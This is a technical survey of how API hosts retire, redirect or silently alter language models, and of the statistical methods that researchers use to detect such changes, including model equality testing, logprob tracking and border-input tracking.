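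| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | The request fails |
| Google, Gemini API | At least two weeks for previews; for stable models, from the same day to four weeks in late 2026 | Some names fail and others redirect |
| Google, Vertex AI | Published retirement dates; new users lose access a month earlier | The request typically fails |

Google sets the two-week minimum in its description of its model names, where it also promises two weeks' notice before a `latest` alias moves. It doesn't always keep to the minimum for previews. On February 26, 2026, it announced that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would end on March 9, and a developer complained about the 11 days' notice in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026). According to the changelog entry for March 9, the model is "shut down" and its name now points to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

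The same description says that stable models "usually don't change", but a stable name can now redirect to another model too. Google made `gemini-3.7-flash` generally available on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, the changelog listed it as deprecated, with its requests already going to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's announcements, shows that `gemini-2.5-pro`, the general release to which Google had redirected the two dated previews in 2025, followed on December 1. Requests for it now go to `gemini-3.8-flash`, a model from a different product line.

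Users can easily get the wrong idea about whether retired model names redirect. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, the user Vu_Thanh_Tung asked what would happen to a hardcoded model name and was told that retired names fail with a 404 error and don't redirect. That is close to the Vertex AI policy in Google Cloud's *Model versions*, but it doesn't match the Gemini API changelog.

All these rules concern the end of a model's life. Researchers have monitored live APIs to study a separate question, whether a pinned snapshot stays constant while the host still offers it.

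### Keeping old models within a checker's reach

Hosts have good reasons to retire models. Each model they offer needs hardware, even if few people use it. Google cited capacity in September 2026 when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who were already using them. This protected existing software but shut out any checker who was new to those models. Safety is another reason, since a host that finds a dangerous flaw in a snapshot will want to move everyone off it quickly.

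Neither reason requires a redirect, since returning an error also frees the hardware and takes the flawed model out of use. Redirecting does keep customers' software running, which helps a business that missed the announcement. But Google already offers `latest` aliases to customers who want automatic upgrades. Someone who pins a specific model has chosen not to have them, and returning an error would respect that choice. A host could also let customers opt in to a named replacement when they set up their software.

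Errors prevent a checker from testing the wrong model, but testing the right one requires that someone has kept its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so it could in principle reload a retired model to settle a dispute. The commitment doesn't entitle a checker to use the model or provide a way to confirm that the stored files are the ones Anthropic served. It also covers only the weights, not the system prompt or safety classifiers used at the time.

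An archive of retired models would be more useful if people checking published results could run the models in it. Anthropic partly did this with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its app and, on request, through the API. Loading an old model for a few approved people should cost far less than serving it to the public, and it would keep a flawed model out of general use. The Codex episode suggests that the developer shouldn't have sole control over who gets access, and that access should last long enough for someone to dispute a published result.

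When an API response names the model that produced it, a test script can compare that name with the one it requested and stop if they differ. This check would have caught the Gemini API's switch in May 2025 at the first request.

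## Llama models on commercial hosts: comparing an API with the published weights

The host supplies the model name in an API response, so checking the name catches only the changes that the host reports. If the developer has published the model's weights, as Meta has for its Llama models, a tester can look for unreported changes by running their own copy and comparing its answers with the host's answers to the same prompts. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model such as GPT-4 because they have no copy of it.

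Because sampling is random, the comparison needs a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one for language models in *Model Equality Testing*. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints serving four Llama models, and 11 did not match Meta's weights.

### How the test works

The checker chooses some prompts and collects $N$ answers to them from the reference copy and $N$ from the host. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of choosing prompt $x$, $P(y\mid x)$ the probability that the reference copy answers it with the text $y$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the same for the host. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two give every answer with equal probability:

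$$H_0:\ \pi(x)\,P(y\mid x)=\pi(x)\,Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for all }x,y$$

The test compares how similar the answers are, because there are too many possible answers to compare how often each one appears. With 25 prompts and 50-token answers, Llama 3 has about $5\times10^{256}$ possible prompt-answer combinations, so two samples may not share a single answer. If both samples come from the same distribution, an answer should resemble those in the other sample about as much as those in its own.

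A function that scores the similarity of two answers is called a kernel. The one that worked best for Gao and colleagues is related to the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. It counts the positions at which they agree:

$$k(z,z')=\mathbf{1}\{x=x'\}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here $z$ is a prompt $x$ together with its answer $y$, $z'$ is another such pair, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $L$ is the maximum length. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so answers to different prompts score 0. The test then estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the average similarity within each set minus twice the average similarity between the sets:

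$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{z\ne z'\in D_P}k(z,z')+\sum_{z\ne z'\in D_Q}k(z,z')\right]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{z\in D_P}\sum_{z'\in D_Q}k(z,z')$$

$D_P$ is the set of samples from the reference copy and $D_Q$ the set from the host.

Suppose there is one prompt, each word is one token, and each side gives three answers:

| Reference copy | Host |
|---|---|
| the cat sat | a cat sat |
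| the cat slept | a dog slept |
| the dog sat | a dog ran |

The first two reference answers agree on "the" and "cat", so their similarity is 2. The three pairs within the reference set score 2, 2 and 1, an average of 5/3. Those within the host's set score 1, 1 and 2, an average of 4/3. The nine pairs that take one answer from each set score 7 in total, an average of 7/9. So

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}=\tfrac{5}{3}+\tfrac{4}{3}-2\times\tfrac{7}{9}=\tfrac{13}{9}\approx1.44$$

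To find out whether 1.44 is large, the checker can use a permutation test. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which answers carry the label "host", so the checker shuffles the labels and calculates the MMD again. There are ten ways to split six answers into two groups of three, and the p-value is the share of these splits with an MMD of 1.44 or more. Two splits reach that level, the real one and the one that swaps "the dog sat" with "a cat sat", so the p-value is 2/10, or 0.2. This is well above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, even though every reference answer starts with "the" and every answer from the host starts with "a". With three answers a side, the p-value can't go below 0.1. Real tests use hundreds of answers, and a computer tries a random selection of shuffles.

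Instead of using a permutation test, a checker with a local copy can measure how large the MMD gets when both sets come from the same model. Gao and colleagues did this for their main results, drawing two fresh sets from the reference copy 1,000 times. The permutation test had similar power (the chance of detecting a real difference).

The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model answers "red car" or "blue bus", half the time each, and another answers "red bus" or "blue car", every word is equally common in its position. The true MMD is zero although the two models never give the same answer. Kernels that avoid this problem need far more samples. On a set of Wikipedia prompts, one that counts only identical answers detected 4-bit quantization about 5% of the time, while the Hamming kernel detected it 93% of the time.

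### Which changes the test detects

Before testing any host, Gao and colleagues checked whether their test could detect changes they had made to models themselves. They had five models continue 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages, at temperature 1 and for up to 50 tokens. The altered versions used 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit weights instead of 32-bit ones, or added a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a host recognise its own text later. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a change, was 77.4%.

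The median conceals a wide spread. These are the detection rates for each model, whose size in billions of weights is part of its name:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |

The test also raised a false alarm in 4% to 7% of comparisons between a model and itself, so its 8% detection rate for the 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B is barely above that. It was also weak at detecting 16-bit weights, but most people accept those as faithful.

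Larger changes were easy to detect. The tests detected a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 every time in the three models tested. They also detected every replacement of a Llama model with one from another family. They detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

### The audit of summer 2024

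The 31 endpoints belonged to nine hosts and served Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each in the 8B and 70B sizes. Gao and colleagues compared each endpoint with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights and flagged it only if it differed from both. They ran the test ten times at a significance level of 1% and required a rejection in at least half the runs. For the 8B models, they added programming tasks and chat prompts and corrected for running several tests. Auditing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

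| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B) |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Replicate | 2 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

A repeat could easily have given a slightly different total because some results were close. Amazon's Llama 3 70B failed 58% of the runs and Groq's Llama 3.1 70B failed 59%, so both counted as failures, while Replicate's Llama 3 70B failed 48% and counted as a pass. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is also a co-founder of Together, whose models all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that Together didn't learn of the work before publication.

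For the small models, passing the test was weak evidence that a host served the published weights unaltered. Under the audit's rules, the test flagged the researchers' own 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B in none of the runs and their 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B in 12%. The host Together passed even though it disclosed that it used quantization.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test by a wide margin, and the audit couldn't determine the cause. On the Wikipedia prompts, the MMD between its Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its answers also varied less than they should have. Continuing a passage about a book of interviews, it named the same publisher and year in all three published examples, while the reference copy wrote three quite different continuations. A temperature below the requested 1 could explain the repetition, but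 it doesn't usually ruin a model's code, and Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B solved only 6% of the programming tasks, against 67% for the 32-bit reference. The researchers' 4-bit copy solved none, but it wrote nonsense where Perplexity wrote plausible but incorrect code, so that form of quantization doesn't fit well either.

Flagged models didn't always perform worse. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B scored 68% on the same tasks, as good as the reference. Groq's scored 26% and Amazon's 52%, but these scores are hard to judge because the reference copy's score fell to 39% with 16-bit weights.

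These results are from July and August 2024 and don't show what these companies serve now. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints while the researchers were still collecting data, and by October Together had changed how it formats prompts.

### Rejection without substitution

The null hypothesis covers everything that shapes an answer, so rejecting it doesn't show which part of the configuration differs. One common cause is the chat template, the text and markers that software puts around each message to separate the user's words from the model's. Gao and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing prompt lengths. The standard template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, but the token counts that hosts reported matched the older Llama 3 template, so the researchers used the older one for their reference copies. Equal token counts make it likely that the templates match but don't prove that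 every word is the same.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how much such details matter. They kept the weights of five small models fixed and changed only the system prompt. A system prompt of a single space was enough to make the MMD test reject three of the five. Across three system prompts, it rejected 10 of 15 cases. They count these rejections as false positives, which is fair if the question is whether the host swapped the model. But the system prompt had changed the answers, so the test was right to reject its null hypothesis. Someone measuring refusals would also want to know about a hidden system prompt.

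Wang and colleagues try to detect swapped models without these alarms by comparing which tools a model chooses. They offer it several interchangeable tools, such as four ways of adding an event to a calendar, and record how often it picks each. This test rejected only 1 of the 15 cases and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. On nine real endpoints reached through OpenRouter, the MMD test rejected eight and the tool test rejected two. Five of the nine reported more prompt tokens than the official template produces, which suggests hidden text, and the tool test accepted four of those five. This pattern supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody outside the hosts knows what they were running. The tool test's tolerance can also make it miss real changes, since it accepted a 4-bit version of one of the two models tried.

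A rejection is more informative if the checker also measures some known alterations. In November 2025, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (*DiFR*) collected answers at temperature 0 from five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each answer through a local copy and measured, token by token, how far the host's choice scored below the copy's top choice. They did the same with local copies quantized in different ways, for comparison. Groq was close to the unaltered 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow was close to the 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further off, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their gap.

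The MMD test repeats a few unusual prompts, so a dishonest host could also evade it by recognising them and answering with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends ordinary user prompts once each. The tester also draws many answers to each prompt from a local copy of the model, scores all the answers by how unexpected their tokens are under that copy, and notes where the host's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from bottom to top. Zhu and colleagues found this test more powerful than the MMD test for the same number of requests. However, it is also sensitive to system prompts, and it rejected 8 of the 15 cases in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

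### Kimi K2 and other open models since 2025

Developers of open models have their own reason to check hosts, because a badly run copy makes the model look bad. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, which it designed as agents that call other software. The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API.

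The first measure is whether the host's model decides to call a tool on the same requests. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the host also made. The score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. A selection of the results for the September version of K2, from November 15, 2025, shows how far hosts differed:

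| Host or software | Tool calls | Agreement ($F_1$) | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (reference) | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | at least 80% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM (self-run) | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | at least 80% | 72% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 51% | 84% |

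An agreement of 80% is better than it sounds, because repeated runs of Moonshot AI's own API agreed with each other only 84% of the time on average. Moonshot therefore set the threshold at 80%, and Groq and Nebius fell clearly below it. The scores measure closeness to Moonshot's own service, which competes with the hosts Moonshot is grading, and a host could differ from that service without being worse.

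The formatting failures probably have little to do with the weights. *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce the official results with vLLM, free serving software that many hosts use. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API, mainly because vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation in plain text. Stray code was also inserted into the prompt, and a strict parser rejected usable calls. Fixing the prompt template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API blocks these with an extra component that vLLM lacked. Several hosts scored within a few points of plain vLLM on format, so they may have lacked this component too.

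Settings that never reach the model can distort test results just as much. In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition at eleven hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores ranging from 36.7% at CompactifAI, which openly sells compressed models, to 93.3% at six hosts. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. An Azure engineer found that an old version of vLLM was ignoring requests for high reasoning effort and always using medium. Within days of the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%.

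Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that, of all the choices in how a tester accesses an open model, the choice of host affects scores the most. When Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, which was then new, accuracy on graduate-level science questions ranged from about 80% at the best hosts to below 40% at the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Part of that gap comes from hosts that rejected requests for exceeding their rate limits, because Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers. Other hosts cut answers short, some because they allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. The older Qwen3 was less affected, which suggests that hosts fix many of these faults in the months after a release. Testers are therefore most likely to get a wrong score if they test a new open model in its first week.

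Moonshot has since widened its checks. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, traces many of the odd scores that users had reported to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's new verifier first checks that a host enforces the right temperature and related settings, and runs the benchmarks only if it does. One benchmark is a mathematics test with very long answers, chosen because short answers can hide the effects of quantization. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

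## Do pinned names stay fixed? Two studies of live APIs

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights, so users can't compare an endpoint with them. To check whether a pinned snapshot such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` stays the same, they can look at what OpenAI reports about its servers or test whether the answers change over time. Ristea and Mavroudis tracked the server reports in spring 2026 and found that they changed constantly. Chauvin and colleagues tested the answers in 2025 and detected no change on any of OpenAI's endpoints. Both studies included `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`.

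### Labels for the backend

In November 2023 OpenAI began returning a string called `system_fingerprint` with some responses. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the weights, infrastructure and other options used to generate a response. At the time, OpenAI expected to change the infrastructure settings "a few times a year".

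Ristea and Mavroudis read this label 69,600 times between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They requested two aliases and four dated snapshots in batches of 100 identical requests, always with the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. All requests came from one account and one US data centre. The label also depends on the settings in the request, so keeping them fixed meant that any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

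| Model name | Share of the commonest label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

OpenAI must have been running several labelled configurations at once. Each name received 116 batches, and four of the six names returned more than 116 different labels, so some batches must have contained more than one label.

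The labels also depend on the model. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 labels with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which is 88% of the alias's labels and 94% of the snapshot's. The alias `gpt-4.1` shared 156 with its dated snapshot, which is 70% of the alias's labels and 96% of the snapshot's. No other pair of names shared any labels. This fits OpenAI's documentation, according to which `gpt-4o` pointed to the August snapshot at the time. A checker could use the same comparison to find out which snapshot an undocumented alias points to.

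That use may not last, because OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for its older API, now marks the field as deprecated, and the newer Responses API doesn't return it.

### Does a new label mean new answers?

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the label can't serve as a stable reference for a test result, and their counts strongly support this. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) adds that users can't go back to an earlier label. Recording a label therefore doesn't let later researchers return to the same configuration to check a result.

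They also conclude that none of the six names leads to a stable enough configuration, but the counts don't establish this. By their definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, and a new label doesn't show how much the configuration changed. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, users "may see different outputs" when the label changes. They may also see the same outputs, for example if OpenAI has only moved the model to a new build of its software.

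Answers can also vary when the label stays the same. In its 2023 demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about Mars, using temperature 0 and the same seed each time. All five replies carried the same label, but there were four different texts among them.

There is some reason to think that the labels track real differences in wording. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the serving software and the type of GPU can be identified from the text that three small open models produce. At temperature 0, the researchers were right every time. At temperature 0.9, they identified the GPU between 47% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. So if two labels stand for two types of GPU, the answers could differ recognisably, though the difference could still be far too small to affect a refusal rate or a test score.

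Ristea and Mavroudis could have tested directly how much the labels matter by comparing the answers returned under different labels. Each request presumably returned an answer to the same prompt as well as a label, but the paper reports only the labels.

### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues examined the model's output instead of its version labels. Their method, logprob tracking, sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the logprobs of the most likely candidates for that token. APIs that support this return between 5 and 20 candidates. The checker collects several responses in each of two periods and compares the average logprobs.

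The list of candidates can vary from one response to the next, because a token near the bottom may drop off it. The missing token's logprob can't be higher than the lowest one on the list, so the method fills the gap with that lowest value. It then averages each token's logprobs within each period and takes the mean absolute difference:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

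Here $n$ is the number of different tokens seen in either period, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the first and second periods.

Suppose an API returns only the top two candidates, and the checker sends three requests on Monday and three on Tuesday. Values in brackets are filled in:

| Request | "Hello" | "Hi" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 | −0.6 | −1.5 | (−1.5) |
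| Monday 2 | −0.7 | −1.4 | (−1.4) |
| Monday 3 | −0.5 | (−1.6) | −1.6 |
| *Monday average* | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Tuesday 1 | −0.9 | −1.1 | (−1.1) |
| Tuesday 2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | (−1.2) |
| Tuesday 3 | −1.1 | −1.3 | (−1.3) |
| *Tuesday average* | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The averages differ by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so

$$S=\frac{0.4+0.3+0.3}{3}\approx0.33$$

The figure for "The" is partly an artefact. The token never appeared on Tuesday, so its filled-in values simply follow those of "Hi".

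A permutation test, like the one used to compare hosts with Llama's weights, can then check whether 0.33 is more than noise. The real split gives the largest $S$, so the p-value is 0.1, the lowest possible with three requests per side. With ten per side, there are 92,378 possible splits, and a real change can give a far smaller p-value.

### How small a change it detects

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure the method's sensitivity. It makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, each on a single real conversation. Others have weights removed, from about one in a thousand up to all of them, or have random noise added to every weight. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models with up to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 altered versions. They mixed their prompts with other traffic so that the logprobs would fluctuate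 as they do on a busy server.

They compared logprob tracking with two other methods by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a method scores a real change higher than a comparison of the model with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 48 |
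| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | about 220,000 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | about 49,000 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the benchmark doesn't firmly show that logprob tracking is more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it is much cheaper and detects smaller changes. If an AUC of 0.9 counts as reliable detection, Model Equality Testing detected missing weights only when half were gone, and the algebra questions when one in sixteen were. Logprob tracking detected the loss of about one in a thousand, the smallest amount tried. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

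All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step did. TinyChange leaves out several changes that matter to someone checking a model, including quantization, a new system prompt and a new safety classifier, so the AUC figures don't show how well the methods would detect those.

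### What $0.14 a year buys

Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. That covers one request an hour, or 8,760 a year, each with one or two tokens in and one token out. But a full test in the benchmark takes 20 requests, ten for each side, so running one every hour would cost about $2.80 a year. Saving the first ten responses and reusing them would cut that by about half.

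The costs given for the other methods, $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Model Equality Testing, follow the same convention, so the claim that logprob tracking is about 1,000 times cheaper than Model Equality Testing holds. An earlier project of this kind, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

In their study of live APIs, Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24, so a lasting change took about a day to show up fully.

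### Thirty-seven suspected changes

They monitored 189 endpoints at ten hosts for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. They had no record of what the hosts had changed, so to avoid false alarms they flagged a change only when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

An $S$ of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The change of 0.33 in the example above wouldn't have counted. The live API monitoring was therefore much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest and could easily have missed a small round of fine-tuning.

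| Host | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A host can quantize these models or change the software that runs them, even though the published weights stay the same. The other three suspected changes affected closed models, including GPT-4o on Azure and xAI's Grok 4.

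OpenAI's endpoints showed no detected changes, and this is probably not luck. At the average rate for all hosts, they would have had about six changes over their combined 6.9 years. But the test counted only changes above a high threshold, measured on the first token of the reply to "x".

Some of the 37 changes may be unimportant or counted twice. Two appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same endpoint. In another case, at Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. When they asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, which makes the findings plausible but doesn't confirm any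 particular one.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. If OpenAI spreads requests over many machines with slightly different software, the label can change from one request to the next while the average of 24 responses stays about the same. Logprob tracking treats such differences between machines as noise. The studies also cover different periods, so a less likely explanation is that OpenAI changed its servers more often in 2026.

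Ristea and Mavroudis warn that OpenAI's configurations vary enough to defeat methods that identify a model by its distribution of outputs. But they didn't test any such method, and the logprobs of `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` showed no large shift between June and December 2025. If OpenAI was already rotating its configurations then, the variation didn't prevent monitoring. OpenAI's older API has fields for both labels and logprobs, so someone could settle the matter by recording both for the same requests.

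A third study tested the same snapshot during the same months. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave it one physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They found no long-term drift in its scores, which agrees with the logprob results. But they found daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variation in the averaged scores and moved the score by up to 14 percentage points. They suggest that OpenAI may serve the model differently when its servers are busy.

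Logprob tracking could have missed such cycles because it compares one whole day with the next, so ups and downs within a day largely cancel out. But the evidence for the cycles is modest. Each average of ten answers had a standard error of about 8 points, while each cycle had an amplitude of about 1.5 points. There was also no peak at exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, which should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours. They found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours. Repeating the study with more problems, and with a model on the researchers' own machine for comparison, would show whether the effect is real.

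Other pinned OpenAI models also look fairly steady on coarse measures such as answer length. The appendix of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) shows that length changed by only about 0.1% a month over more than 13 months for `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`, the two snapshots in the 2023 dispute over GPT-4. But the answers of `gpt-4-0125-preview` became about 4% shorter each month. Length can also depend on what people ask, so this is a reason to look more closely at that model, not proof that OpenAI changed it.

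*Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) tested `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` on 164 programming tasks in April and May 2026 and again in August. The success rate was 93% the first time and 92% the second, and the outcome was the same on 97.6% of tasks. Because the model solved nearly every task the first time, the second run could not have shown much improvement, but it would have shown a serious decline.

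### Detecting changes without logprobs

Logprob tracking works only where the host returns logprobs. When Chauvin and colleagues checked the gateway OpenRouter, 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned them. In February 2026, several of the same researchers published Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the text of the answer (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

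A *border input* is a prompt for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At a low temperature, a tiny change to the model can break the tie. If only two tokens are in play and the leader's score is ahead by $d$, the formula for temperature gives the leader a probability of

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, the leading token on a border input with a lead of 0.01 appears 73% of the time. If a change to the model widens the lead by 0.04, that token appears 99% of the time, and a checker will soon notice that the other token has almost disappeared. On an ordinary prompt with a lead of 1, the same change has no visible effect, because the leading token already appears practically every time. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes undetectable if one token leads and ever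 easier to detect if two or more are tied.

Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and batch-size effects produce many near-ties that flip from one request to the next, even at temperature 0. Such a flip produced the Queens and New York City answers about Feynman. This comparison relies on that noise, which makes other comparisons harder.

To find border inputs, the checker sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. The checker then sends each border input 50 times to record how often each answer appears. For a later test, five border inputs sent three times each are enough.

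The test compares the new answers with the recorded ones using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. Suppose a prompt originally gave "Yes" and "No" half the time each. If three new requests give two of one answer and one of the other, the distance is 1/6. If all three agree, it is 1/2. An unchanged model will give three matching answers a quarter of the time by chance, so the method averages the distance over five prompts. The average should be about 0.25 for an unchanged model and 0.5 for one that now gives only one answer to each prompt.

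On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC for a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Its $2.20 covers a complete set of 15 new requests every hour, so it should be compared with the $1.40 that hourly logprob tests would cost with saved reference responses, not with $0.14. Testing without logprobs therefore costs little extra.

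The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. In a separate search, they found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none for the same model on Amazon's. A border input found at one host was only somewhat more likely than other prompts to be one at another host of the same model, so a checker needs to run a new search for each endpoint.

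They then monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this test. The host Together's public changelog independently confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, Together redirected `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to a different model with twice as many weights. This is much better evidence than there is for any of the 37 earlier cases. It is also the same kind of event as Google's redirect of a dated Gemini name. The paper tentatively links two more of the eight, both for a DeepSeek model at other hosts, to a similar redirect at Together six days earlier. This is a guess, since one host's changelog doesn't show what its competitors did.

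### What continuous monitoring misses

The newest models are often the hardest to monitor. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites Microsoft's documentation, which lists logprobs and temperature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure. Logprob tracking needs the first and B3IT relies on the second. GPT-6 Astra supports neither, so neither method works on it as designed. Hosts can also block the cheapest probes. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API still allowed them.

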